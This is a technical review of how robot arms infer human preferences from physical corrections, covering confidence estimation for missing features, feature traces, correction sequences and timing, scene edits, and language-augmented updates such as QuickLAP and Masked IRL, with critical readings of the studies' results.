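θ ← θ + α × w × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

At w = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at w = 0 the weights don't change. To turn β̂ into a probability, the researchers needed a set of pushes for which they already knew the answer. They also estimated β̂ separately for each feature to allow for accidental side effects.

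### Tests with demonstrations and corrections

Twelve people guided a seven-joint JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β, so the method behaved as it should in both cases.

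Changing the starting position led the robot to make a mistake. People were again protecting their own bodies, but some of their paths now also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path around themselves, and the robot's confidence was low for their demonstrations. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, though it still slightly favored the laptop hypothesis.

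The robot could also be unsure about a feature it did have. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The feature adds up distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal path drops at once and then skims the surface, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, although all 12 together pointed to the right weights.

To test corrections, the researchers had another 12 people each make single pushes to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from them, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had represented various subsets of the features. It was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. The represented features still changed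 noticeably during pushes meant to correct something else, so a robot that learned from every push would have inferred preferences that people did not have.

The user study tested the method live with 12 participants, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. Each person tried a robot with a fixed β and one that estimated it, without knowing how either worked.

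When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001), and the learned weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Bobu and colleagues take this to mean that their method is no worse in ordinary cases, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest slowdown of the kind in the table above. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not feel that the robot understood or completed the task better. This is reasonable, since a robot that ignores a push still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

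### What low and high confidence can hide

The correlated demonstrations have the same problem as the coffee scene, where the wrong feature explained the pull well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the robot's hypothesis space grows, and the effort formula shows why. Suppose the robot in the earlier example also had a feature for distance from a vase, and the sideways part of the push changed it. The smallest push that reproduces both changes would then be the one the person made, so the difference in effort would fall to zero and confidence would rise without limit, even if the person was thinking of neither the table nor the vase. With a very flexible model, such as a neural network, any single input may fit some hypothesis.

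Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a noisily rational model that describes the person badly. The gradual lowering of the cup is an example of the second problem. The robot had the right feature, but people did not move in the way its formula rated as best.

The designer also has to calibrate the method by hand. If the assumed spread of unexplained pushes is far too narrow or far too wide, the robot never detects a missing feature. The researchers set the spread using labelled pushes from the earlier experiment, which used the same robot and similar tasks. In a home, nobody would have labelled examples of corrections about features that the designer never thought of.

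### Teaching the missing feature

Learning less from a push prevents a mistake, but the robot still doesn't do what the person wanted. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when β̂, its estimate of situational confidence, falls below a threshold. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and updates the weights again. The new feature should now be the one the push changed most, so the one-at-a-time rule can pick it.

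The person teaches with feature traces, which are paths from a state where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. To teach distance from a laptop, they hold the arm over the laptop and move it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. They only have to keep the feature decreasing as they move, without assigning a number to each position, which people do unreliably.

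A neural network φ learns to give each state s a value for the feature. Training uses the two-option formula with β = 1, replacing the rewards of two paths with the feature values of two states. The formula then gives P(s > s′), the probability that s has more of the feature than s′.

For every pair of states in a trace, the earlier one should score higher, and the ordering loss is −log P for that pair. A trace of 31 states contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces supply 4,650 comparisons. But these comparisons don't put the traces on a common scale. One trace could run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0, and both would be in the right order. A second loss therefore compares the starts of different traces with each other, and likewise the ends:

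−log P(s > s′) − log P(s′ > s)

The loss for a pair of states is smallest when the two states have equal values, which makes both probabilities 0.5. Ten traces add 90 of these pairs, and the network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. If a trace has to begin or end partway, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

### Feature traces against demonstrations

The main alternative is deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on full demonstrations to score behaviour directly. The network has to learn which features matter and how much each one counts from the same data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the earlier work and compared the two approaches on a real JACO arm, with an expert teacher. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked a different feature: distance from a laptop, the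 table or a person.

The reward learned from feature traces was closer to the true reward than the one learned from demonstrations at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), and paths planned with it scored better under the true reward. The demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states against 31 per trace. But someone who gives traces for a laptop has already told the robot which feature is missing, while a robot learning from demonstrations has to infer it. The result is good evidence for asking people about features directly, but weaker evidence about the learning algorithm itself.

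Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features in a simulator. Their features had far smaller errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from an expert's (p = 0.096). When the robot lacked only one feature, a novice's version of it still led to a better reward than the alternative trained on expert demonstrations, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. The advantage disappeared when the researchers built whole rewards from the novices' features, probably because the errors in several features add up, though Bobu and colleagues also point out that the novices had to work in a simulator while the expert demonstrations came from the real arm.

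### The burden on the teacher

Each novice gave ten traces for practice and ten more for each of the three features. An expert needed only four traces to teach distance from the table or the laptop, but more for a complicated feature such as passing between two objects. Participants mostly understood what to show the robot. Several complained about the interface, and one "found it frustrating doing that with a mouse".

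Some features would be awkward to teach even with a good interface. A trace for keeping a cup upright starts with the cup upside down, so the person would need to empty it first. Ngui and colleagues collect traces with a virtual robot partly because putting it in a bad position can't damage anything. Bobu and colleagues expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, where people may not know what to demonstrate, and with hard limits, where the feature changes suddenly. All their participants taught features that the researchers had described to them. It is still unclear how well people could teach a feature they had noticed only because a robot got it wrong.

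The robot may also ask the person for ten unnecessary traces, because an unusual or clumsy push can lower its confidence even when it already represents the right feature.

Traces can also contain spurious correlations. Moving the arm away from a laptop changes the position of every joint, and the network may rely on one of those changes instead. The full description of the arm and the objects had 97 numbers, and networks trained on it often learned such correlations. The researchers cut it to 36, then had to train each feature on positions alone or orientation alone. Ngui and colleagues also found, with the cup and the laptop, that traces that move only the arm cannot separate objects standing side by side.

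### When the feature exists but no longer fits

A robot that asks for a new feature after every push it cannot explain may learn the same feature several times. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that has learned to avoid a laptop in one place. Someone moves the laptop, the robot carries coffee over it, and a person pushes the arm away. The learned feature still marks the old location, so it cannot explain the push, and situational confidence is low even though the robot already has a laptop feature.

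They argue that such a push is useful even when the person makes it perfectly, because it shows that the robot's representation no longer matches the person's and can help locate the mismatch. Their method shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back by the distance the object has moved, as if the object were still in its old place. It then recalculates the robot's confidence for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature along with the object. If none does, the feature the person cares about is probably missing from the robot's representation, and the robot asks the person to teach it.

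In the example, the robot had learned one feature near a laptop and another near a vase, without knowing which object either belonged to. Around the laptop's new position, both features had a count of zero on the planned path and the corrected one, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the first feature's count was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the second's stayed at zero. The correction had reduced exposure to the first feature, so the robot attached that feature to the laptop.

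The diagnosis assumes that each correction is about one feature. It is easiest when the robot knows which object moved, since otherwise it has to try several possible shifts. If the laptop and the vase had moved together by the same amount, the robot could not tell from the shift which of them a feature belonged to. Lourenço and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated arm, with no user study. They leave open how to recognise a feature that the robot learned wrongly from too little data, and how to tell any of these problems from a poor model of the person.

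More recent work uses language models to repair the feature list without traces. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model takes a demonstration and the robot's current reward estimate, identifies a missing feature and writes code to calculate it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from a correction in words, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. The language model checks whether the existing features cover the request, as situational confidence does for a push. It can then add a feature, widen one from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that no longer matters.

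In simulated navigation tasks, the 2024 method, which can only add features, scored a perfect 1.00 on a normalised reward scale when the robot lacked a feature. When the robot had the right feature but defined it too narrowly, the method scored 0.59.

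## Using the order and timing of corrections, and edits to the scene

A robot can have every feature it needs and still misinterpret a push if it treats it in isolation. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves the bag the right way but squeezes it, and the second brings the other arm across and restores the bag's shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone may infer that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed.

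### Pushes that only make sense together

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of corrections instead. Each push bends the path left by the previous one, which gives a series of intended trajectories, ξ₁ to ξ_K. If a_t is the force of push t, the score of the sequence under weights θ is:

D = Σ α^(K−t) × R(ξ_t) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of all the paths, and α, a number below 1, makes earlier paths count for less. The second sum is the person's effort, weighted by γ. The auxiliary reward, D, represents a trade-off in which people will briefly accept a worse path if it leads to a better one, but won't crush the bag just to save themselves a push.

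The noisily rational model then compares D with D*, the best score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights:

P(sequence) ≈ exp(D − D*)

The comparison with D* allows for a temporary squeeze, because if people can move only one arm at a time, even the best sequence for someone who cares about the bag will squeeze it briefly. Finding D* requires searching over when to push as well as how. This is too slow to do during the task, so the researchers calculate D* beforehand for each candidate set of weights.

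In an invented version of the task, a careful person values progress towards the dry side at 1 and distortion of the bag at −4, while a careless person values only progress.

| Path | Progress | Distortion | Reward, careful | Reward, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a push on the near arm | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| After a second push, on the far arm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
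| If the second push were on the near arm again | 4 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the person is careful or careless, and effort doesn't matter. The first push is 2 points worse than leaving the robot alone for a careful person, but it is the best push available for a careless one. The robot's belief that the person is careful falls to 12%. The second push, on the far arm, is the best option for a careful person and 1 point worse than the best option for a careless one. If the robot treats the two pushes as independent, its belief that the person is careful recovers only to 27%.

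With α = 0.5, the sequence scores 2 for the careful person, who could not have scored higher. It scores 4 for the careless person, who could have scored 5 by pushing the near arm twice. The probability that the person is careful is now 73%. But the two methods give the same result after the first push, so a robot that reasons about sequences may still handle the bag badly until the second push.

Li and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One treated each correction as independent, and the other waited until the end and compared the final path with the robot's original plan. Fifteen people first steered simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could correct the path almost perfectly. With two robots that had to keep formation, the final-path method did much worse, because even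 good corrections left parts of the path wrong.

Nine people then pushed two real Franka arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each, in a task where every useful push had a side effect. The robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates, so guessing would succeed about 33% of the time. It was right 82% of the time when it used the sequence, 53% when it used the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated the corrections as independent.

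The sample was small, and the researchers had told participants which priorities to convey. A home robot would also face far more than the study's three candidates. More fundamentally, the method can recognise a side effect only if the person then repairs it. If someone pulls a coffee cup down, tips it slightly and lets go, the robot has no second push to learn from.

### The moment a person steps in

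The pull in the coffee scene moved the cup closer to the table and further from the laptop by equal amounts. The timing of the pull might show whether the person was correcting the cup's height or its distance from the laptop. A person who pulls as soon as the cup rises, well before it reaches the laptop, is probably thinking about height. A pull just as the arm reaches the laptop is better evidence that the person was thinking about the laptop.

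*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a coarse version of this idea. The learning system labels the robot's actions good enough while the person leaves it alone, and bad in the last stretch before a takeover. It also learns from what the person does next. The researchers tested this on a small car taking a sharp corner, with a human supervisor who took over when necessary. A system that copied only the supervisor's recoveries learned to avoid collisions with less data, but it kept weaving because recoveries are jerky. The system that also used timing drove more smoothly. However, the supervisor had practised intervening consistently, and in a simulated racing game, inconsistent interventions limited how well the car could learn.

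In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether the timing of corrections could help a robot infer where the person wanted it to go. They used data from the task in which people supervised an arm putting coloured shapes into holes, now with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections. They trained one model to predict when people would step in, given the robot's path and the correct hole. Its inputs included how directly the arm was heading for the hole and how steadily it was moving.

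Bayes' rule turns this model round. If people would have been likely to step in at that moment had the red hole been correct, and unlikely to do so had it been the green one, the timing favors red. A second model uses the place where the person grabs the arm and the direction of their first movement to predict where they will let go, and from that the likely goal. The combined model multiplies the two:

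P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(predicted release point | goal)^0.2

Suppose the hand's first movement fits two holes equally well, but the timing has a probability of 0.3 for one hole and 0.1 for the other. The combined model then gives the first hole a probability of 71%. The researchers chose the exponent of 0.8 because it worked best in a trial on corrections from the first 80% of the robot's path.

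They measured how far each model's estimate was from the positions where a shape would fall into the hole. For corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combined model did better than timing alone or movement alone. When they also included corrections that began later, the combined model did worse than movement alone. Timing also added nothing once the robot had data on where the person let go, since people usually let go very close to the hole.

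In a later analysis of the same data, Wang and Fitzgerald kept the 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the path, about a quarter of the total. The advantage of timing therefore applied to a minority of corrections, though an early guess would be most useful for these.

The later study used behavior from both before and after the intervention. One rule assumed that the person saw the robot's behavior as getting steadily worse as the intervention approached. Another assumed that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the planned one. Combining the two gave the best average estimate of the goal, but the improvement over either rule alone was not statistically significant. Assuming a steady decline could also create new spurious correlates. If an arm approaches both a laptop and a person before someone stops it, both distances fit the decline.

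Both studies analysed recorded corrections, so no robot used timing to change its behavior while a person was correcting it. The study of 3,585 corrections also covered only the first correction in each attempt. Its models inferred the position of a hole, which is easier to infer than the reasons for choosing a path. Using the timing of a pull to tell whether a correction was about height or distance to a laptop is a natural extension, but these results don't establish that it works.

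### What else affects timing

People also step in at different times for reasons unrelated to the goal. In the earlier study of robot competence, Wang and colleagues found that people corrected a competent robot sooner than an incompetent one. When the arm took efficient, predictable paths, people corrected the competent robot with 14% of the path remaining and the incompetent one with 5% remaining. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They recommend giving less weight to the motion before a correction when the robot is incompetent.

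People's reluctance to correct the incompetent robot also makes a lack of correction an unreliable sign of approval. They did not correct 11% of its impending failures, compared with 3% of the competent robot's. A system that labels all behavior before a takeover as good enough would learn from those failures as if people had approved of them.

*MILE* (2025) models some of these influences by making a person's decision to step in depend on what they expect the robot to do next and on the effort of taking over. Personal habits also matter. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes novices who relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving, and an experienced participant who deliberately gave the robot time to explore first.

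Many interventions may mean only that the robot has stopped making progress. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to take over simulated robots when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A stall is a good reason to step in, but it is weak evidence of which feature the robot got wrong.

### Moving the objects and replaying the motion

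The order and timing of corrections add context to a push, but the push still changes many features of the arm's motion. In FERRET, a system by Ngui and colleagues, the robot instead replays the same motion while the person edits the scene, for instance by sliding a laptop out of the way, until the motion is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path stay the same throughout, so none of them can explain the edit.

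The person works in extended reality and can also change an object's properties, such as swapping an empty cup for a full one. Some preferences are easier to express this way, and some are impossible to express by moving the arm. For example, if a cup and a laptop are both on the table, pushing the arm won't change the distance between them.

FERRET learns from feature traces, which can now consist of a moving object and a fixed motion. The original method for learning from traces fed the positions of the robot and the objects straight into a neural network, and Ngui and colleagues tried two alternatives.

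Their relational model looks at one pair at a time: the robot's gripper and an object. For each pair, it receives the object's type, properties such as whether it is open or fragile, and the gripper's position relative to it. Sliding a laptop 10 cm to the left therefore has the same effect on that pair as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, and the model can learn from either. A network g scores each pair r, and the model pools the scores over all the objects:

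pooled score = τ × log Σ exp(g(r) / τ)

This is a soft maximum, so one high-scoring object is enough to make the whole feature high. With τ = 0.5, the value in the study, scores of 2 for a laptop and 0 for a cup give a pooled score of 2.01. The model then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

The graph model represents the scene as a network of points, one for the gripper and several for each object. Links between the points carry relative positions, and the model passes information along them before it calculates the feature. Objects are also linked to one another, so the model can represent an open cup next to a laptop, which the relational model cannot. This flexibility also makes it easier for an irrelevant object's position to affect the result. Ngui and colleagues tested two versions, which differ in how they scale distances and how many times they pass information along the links.

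Using traces in which only the arm moved, all the models eventually learned to avoid a laptop that stood alone, but none could single out the laptop when a cup was beside it. With traces in which the laptop moved, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature. The graph models marked too wide an area, and the original method could not connect the feature to the laptop.

In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph models did better here, with close to zero error when the cup was closed and the laptop should not have mattered. These more flexible models were better at learning when an object mattered, though worse than the simpler model at finding the right one.

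The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds. They produced all the traces themselves, so the experiment shows what the models can learn from well-chosen edits, but not what edits other people would make.

### What changes when a laptop moves

Ngui and colleagues argue that because the motion is fixed, the moved object is the only possible explanation for an edit. This is true of the object but not of the feature. Suppose an arm passes directly over a laptop, with a cup 20 cm to the laptop's left and the edge of the table 60 cm to its right. The person can either drag the arm or slide the laptop 30 cm to the right:

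| Feature | Change if the arm moves | Change if the laptop moves |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from arm to laptop | +30 cm | +30 cm |
| Distance from arm to cup | +30 cm | 0 |
| Distance from arm to table edge | −30 cm | 0 |
| Distance from laptop to cup | 0 | +30 cm |
| Distance from laptop to table edge | 0 | −30 cm |
| Posture of the arm | Changes | 0 |

The edit rules out the arm's distance from the cup, its distance from the table edge and its posture as the subject of the correction. But it also separates the laptop from the cup, so someone might have moved the laptop because they were worried about a spill. The edit fits both explanations equally well, just as the original coffee scene fit explanations based on the table and the laptop equally well.

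The relational model could not make this particular mistake because its inputs do not include the distance between laptop and cup. Its success therefore depends partly on a design choice that happened to suit the task. If the person had wanted to protect the laptop from the cup, the model could only have fit the edit using the laptop's distance from the arm, which would be another case of a robot lacking the feature the person cares about. The graph models can represent both explanations. This ambiguity may partly account for their overly wide areas, though the experiment did not test for it.

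Using both kinds of correction would narrow down the possible features further. In the table, only the distance from arm to laptop increases in both columns, so it is the simplest explanation when a person makes both corrections. But a person who wanted the cup far from both the arm and the laptop might also make them.

Work on reward learning in several environments supports the general idea. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes behavior can remove ambiguities that a single environment leaves, and that the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Larian and colleagues likewise select environments for the new constraints they offer. In both cases, the person chooses between actions within each environment. A scene edit instead compares one motion,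 ξ, in two scenes, which gives a different inequality:

θ · [Φ(ξ, edited scene) − Φ(ξ, original scene)] ≥ 0

Any feature that depends only on the motion cancels out. Features that involve the moved object remain, and there may be several. A person editing the scene might also move the laptop to the nearest free space, or move whichever object is lightest, rather than choose the layout that would teach the robot most.

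A robot can learn from arrangements that people made before it arrived. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Their algorithm uses the state of a simulated environment to infer which side effects a robot should avoid and how people like things organised. An edit to the scene is more specific, because it shows which object moved and what the robot was doing at the time. But in a real home, someone who moves a laptop out of a robot's way may only want to save the laptop this time, not to teach the robot where it should go.

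## Combining a physical correction with spoken words

Someone who pushes a robot arm, or slides a laptop out of its way, can also say why. If the person in the opening coffee scene says "too high" while pulling the arm, the robot can tell that the correction is about the cup's height above the table rather than its distance from the laptop. The pull shows how much lower the cup should go, which the words don't specify.

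Spoken words can be ambiguous too. "Stay away!" gives a reason for a correction but doesn't name the object. If a driver shouts it while steering away from a traffic cone and towards a puddle, they probably mean the cone. If the turn takes the car away from both a cone and another vehicle, they could mean either. Speech therefore helps most when it and the physical correction leave different things unclear.

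### Two calls to a language model

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats a person's words as a second measurement of their reward weights, alongside the push. The first version covered a simulated car, and the version presented at a robotics conference in July 2026 added a robot arm.

Each correction triggers two calls to a language model, which was GPT-4o in the experiments. The first call returns a mask, with a 1 for each feature the words are about and a 0 for every other feature. The prompt contains the person's words, how much the push changed each feature, and a warning that a feature can be irrelevant even if it changed a lot.

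The second call proposes a shift μ in each feature's weight, with a confidence m between 0 and 1. (This μ is unrelated to the one that set how far a push bends a path.) For "Stay away from the cones", the mask should contain only the cones, with a large shift and high confidence. For "Stay away!" beside a cone and a puddle, it may contain both, with smaller shifts and less confidence.

The mask sets the prior variance σ_p², which is how freely a weight may change. In the driving experiments this was about 1 for a marked feature and one millionth for an unmarked one. The confidence sets the language variance σ_L², which is how far the proposed shift might be from the right one:

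σ_L² = k² × (1 − m)² / (ε + m)²

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With k = 1, the variance is about 81 at a confidence of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 0.012 at 0.9, so the robot goes from nearly ignoring the words to nearly obeying them.

### Deriving the update

Let δ be the change in one feature's weight. The push, the words and the prior each add a term to the log-probability of δ:

δ × ΔΦ − (μ − δ)² / 2σ_L² − δ² / 2σ_p²

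The first term comes from the same approximation as the all-at-once rule and favours changes in the direction of the push. The second penalises a change that differs from the language model's proposal, and the third penalises any change at all. The most probable δ is where the derivative equals zero:

ΔΦ + (μ − δ)/σ_L² − δ/σ_p² = 0

δ = (ΔΦ + μ/σ_L²) / (1/σ_L² + 1/σ_p²)

Abi Nader and colleagues write the result as (σ_L²ΔΦ + μ) / (σ_L²/σ_p² + 1), which is the same expression with the top and bottom multiplied by σ_L². A third arrangement is easier to interpret:

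δ = w × μ + (1 − w) × σ_p²ΔΦ, where w = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_L²)

The quantity σ_p²ΔΦ is the change that the all-at-once rule would make from the push alone, with σ_p² as its learning rate. So the robot takes a weighted average of the push's update and the language model's proposal. These invented cases show the effect of each quantity:

| Case | ΔΦ | μ | σ_L² | σ_p² | Change in weight, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
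| Push and words agree | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Language model is unsure | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Push goes the wrong way | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mask leaves the feature out | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

In the first case, the push alone would give 0.2 and the language model outputs 0.3. The variances are equal, so the result is halfway between the two values. The third case resembles one participant in the later driving study, who told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. The push alone would have lowered the weight by 0.2, but with the words included, the weight rises slightly.

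The method filters out side effects by using what the person says to tell which changes were intended. If a pull tips a coffee cup but the person talks only about the cup's height, the weight for keeping it upright should hardly change.

The mask does not always prevent an update, though. By the formula, a confidence of exactly 1 makes σ_L² zero, and the weight then changes by the full μ even if the mask left the feature out. The method also caps μ at five times the size of the feature's change, to keep the updates stable. If the push did not change a feature, the cap is zero and words cannot affect that feature's weight. For example, someone who lowers a level cup and adds "and keep it level" would teach the robot nothing about tilt.

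The formula also treats errors in μ as unrelated to errors in the push, although the language model's input includes what the push changed. If the model mistakes a side effect for the person's aim, the robot in effect counts that side effect twice. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence scores are meaningful, and they call calibrating language models an open problem.

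### What language added in the robot-arm simulation

In the robot-arm task, a simulated arm carries a red block past a green one to a target zone. Avoiding the green block often means moving away from the target, so a push changes both distances. The simulated person accompanies the pushes with one of six utterances, from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!".

To measure error, the researchers scaled the learned and true weights to the same length and averaged the squared differences over the features.

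| What changed the weights | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes alone | 0.1018 | |
| Pushes with the mask | 0.1000 | 2% |
| Language model's shift alone | 0.0427 | 58% |
| Pushes and shift combined | 0.0444 | 56% |

With seven features, an error of 0.1018 corresponds to an angle of about 50° between the learned weights and the true ones, and an error of 0.0444 to about 32°. Language clearly helped, but the combined method was no better than the language model's shift alone.

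The mask's poor result is surprising. If the main problem was that pushes changed the weights of irrelevant features, a good mask should have removed most of the error. Either the masks were often wrong, or most of the error lay in how far the relevant weights moved. The language model can propose a shift of up to five times the feature's change, while a push moves a marked weight by roughly the change itself. Part of the improvement may therefore come from larger steps rather than a better understanding of the person. A push-only robot with a higher learning rate would be a useful comparison.

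The label "language alone" is also somewhat misleading for the third method. The push did not enter its update formula, but the language model still received the feature changes and the current weights in its prompt. Without this context, the error was much higher because the language model could not work out what phrases such as "Careful!" referred to. The simulation is therefore good evidence for interpreting words together with a push, but it doesn't show that the robot needs to add the push again through the formula.

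### Where the 70% reduction holds

The 2026 abstract reports that QuickLAP reduced error by over 70% across the robot-arm and driving simulations, compared with pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the signals. The results for individual scenes are more mixed:

| Scene | Pushes alone | Pushes with mask | Combined | Reduction from pushes alone | Reduction from pushes with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
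| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% | 57% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% | 75% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% | 17% |
| Four lanes, with several other cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% | 28% |
| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% | 56% |

The 70% reduction holds relative to pushes alone in the two simplest driving scenes, and relative to the masked method in only one of them. The average reduction relative to pushes alone across the four driving scenes is 59%. The best result, an average error of 0.076, is also the least certain, because the reported spread across phrasings was larger than that average.

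The results may have been weaker on busy roads because the simulated person cared even more about other cars than about cones, with a true weight of 50 for cars and 40 for cones. But all six phrasings expressed a wish to avoid the cone. A mask that correctly limits the update to cones would discard whatever the push showed about cars.

After one correction, the method's average error in the driving scenes was lower than that of the other two methods after four. Even a vague warning nearly halved the error in these scenes. The average error was about 0.514 with pushes alone, 0.277 with "Be careful", and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone".

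### Tests with people

Twelve expert users first corrected the simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse while speaking into a microphone. The two versions that used language had similar errors, and both did better than the version that used pushes alone. Recording, transcribing and interpreting an utterance took roughly three to six seconds, which is slow for a correction made while an arm is moving.

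Fifteen other people then taught a simulated car with a steering wheel. Many had technical backgrounds, although the researchers call them non-experts. Each person watched the desired driving first, then taught the car with three methods, each in a different scene. Abi Nader and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Pushes alone | Language alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
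| Robot understood and learned (1–7) | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Robot collaborated (1–7) | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability (1–7) | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Preference rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

The combined method had significantly lower error than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both. They also rated it higher than pushes alone for understanding them and for collaborating with them. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant. Every average rating was below the midpoint of the scale.

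This study supports the formula more strongly than the simulations do. Language alone lost nearly all of its advantage because people said things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any of the robot's features. Keeping the push in the update let the robot learn even when the words helped little. The context in the prompt also helped with recognition errors. When one participant's "cone" was transcribed as "coin", the language model could still identify the object because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

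The improvement was much smaller with real people, however. The combined method reduced error by 21% compared with pushes alone, versus an average of 54% in simulations of the same three scenes.

### Teaching a reward what to ignore

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, also uses a language model to identify what matters, but it learns from complete demonstrations instead of pushes. It trains one neural network to score the robot's behaviour for many different instructions. The network receives 19 numbers describing the gripper, a laptop, a table and a person. With few demonstrations, it can easily learn to rely on numbers that have nothing to do with the instruction.

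For each instruction, the language model marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. Suppose the instruction is "Stay close to the table" and a state has a reward of 1.2. If moving the laptop lowers the reward to 0.9, the network is relying on the laptop, and the training loss rises by 0.3. The full loss is:

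total loss = demonstration loss + λ × sum of |r(state with an irrelevant number changed) − r(state)|

The first part rewards the network for explaining the demonstrations, and λ sets how strongly the second part discourages it from using irrelevant numbers. With the masking loss, the network can still use the laptop's position if the demonstrations support it strongly enough, even when the language model has left out the laptop by mistake. Replacing the irrelevant numbers with zeros would be simpler, but the network could then never learn about the laptop after such a mistake.

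When a person doesn't mention a feature, QuickLAP keeps its current weight, whereas Masked IRL learns a reward for that instruction that ignores the feature. Ignoring the feature could be dangerous if someone says "stay away from the laptop" and takes it for granted that the coffee should stay in the cup. In the simulations, each instruction described the features that the simulated person cared about, so the features it left out really were irrelevant.

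The researchers tested Masked IRL on a Franka arm handing over a mug, first in simulation and then on a real robot. In simulation, a network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL. Replacing irrelevant numbers with zeros required up to 33% more demonstrations. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks supplied by the researchers but poorly with the language model's own masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The masking loss was much less sensitive to errors in the masks.

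For the real robot, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Compared with using no masks, perfect masks lowered regret by 59.4% and the language model's masks lowered it by 44.8%. The difference indicates how much the language model's mistakes reduced the benefit, although both results come from demonstrators who were trying to follow a stated preference.

### Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path

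Masked IRL also tries to clarify vague instructions before it makes a mask. The language model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then looks for an instruction that would explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If someone says "Stay away" and their path keeps further from the table than the shortest path does, the clarified instruction is "Stay away from the table."

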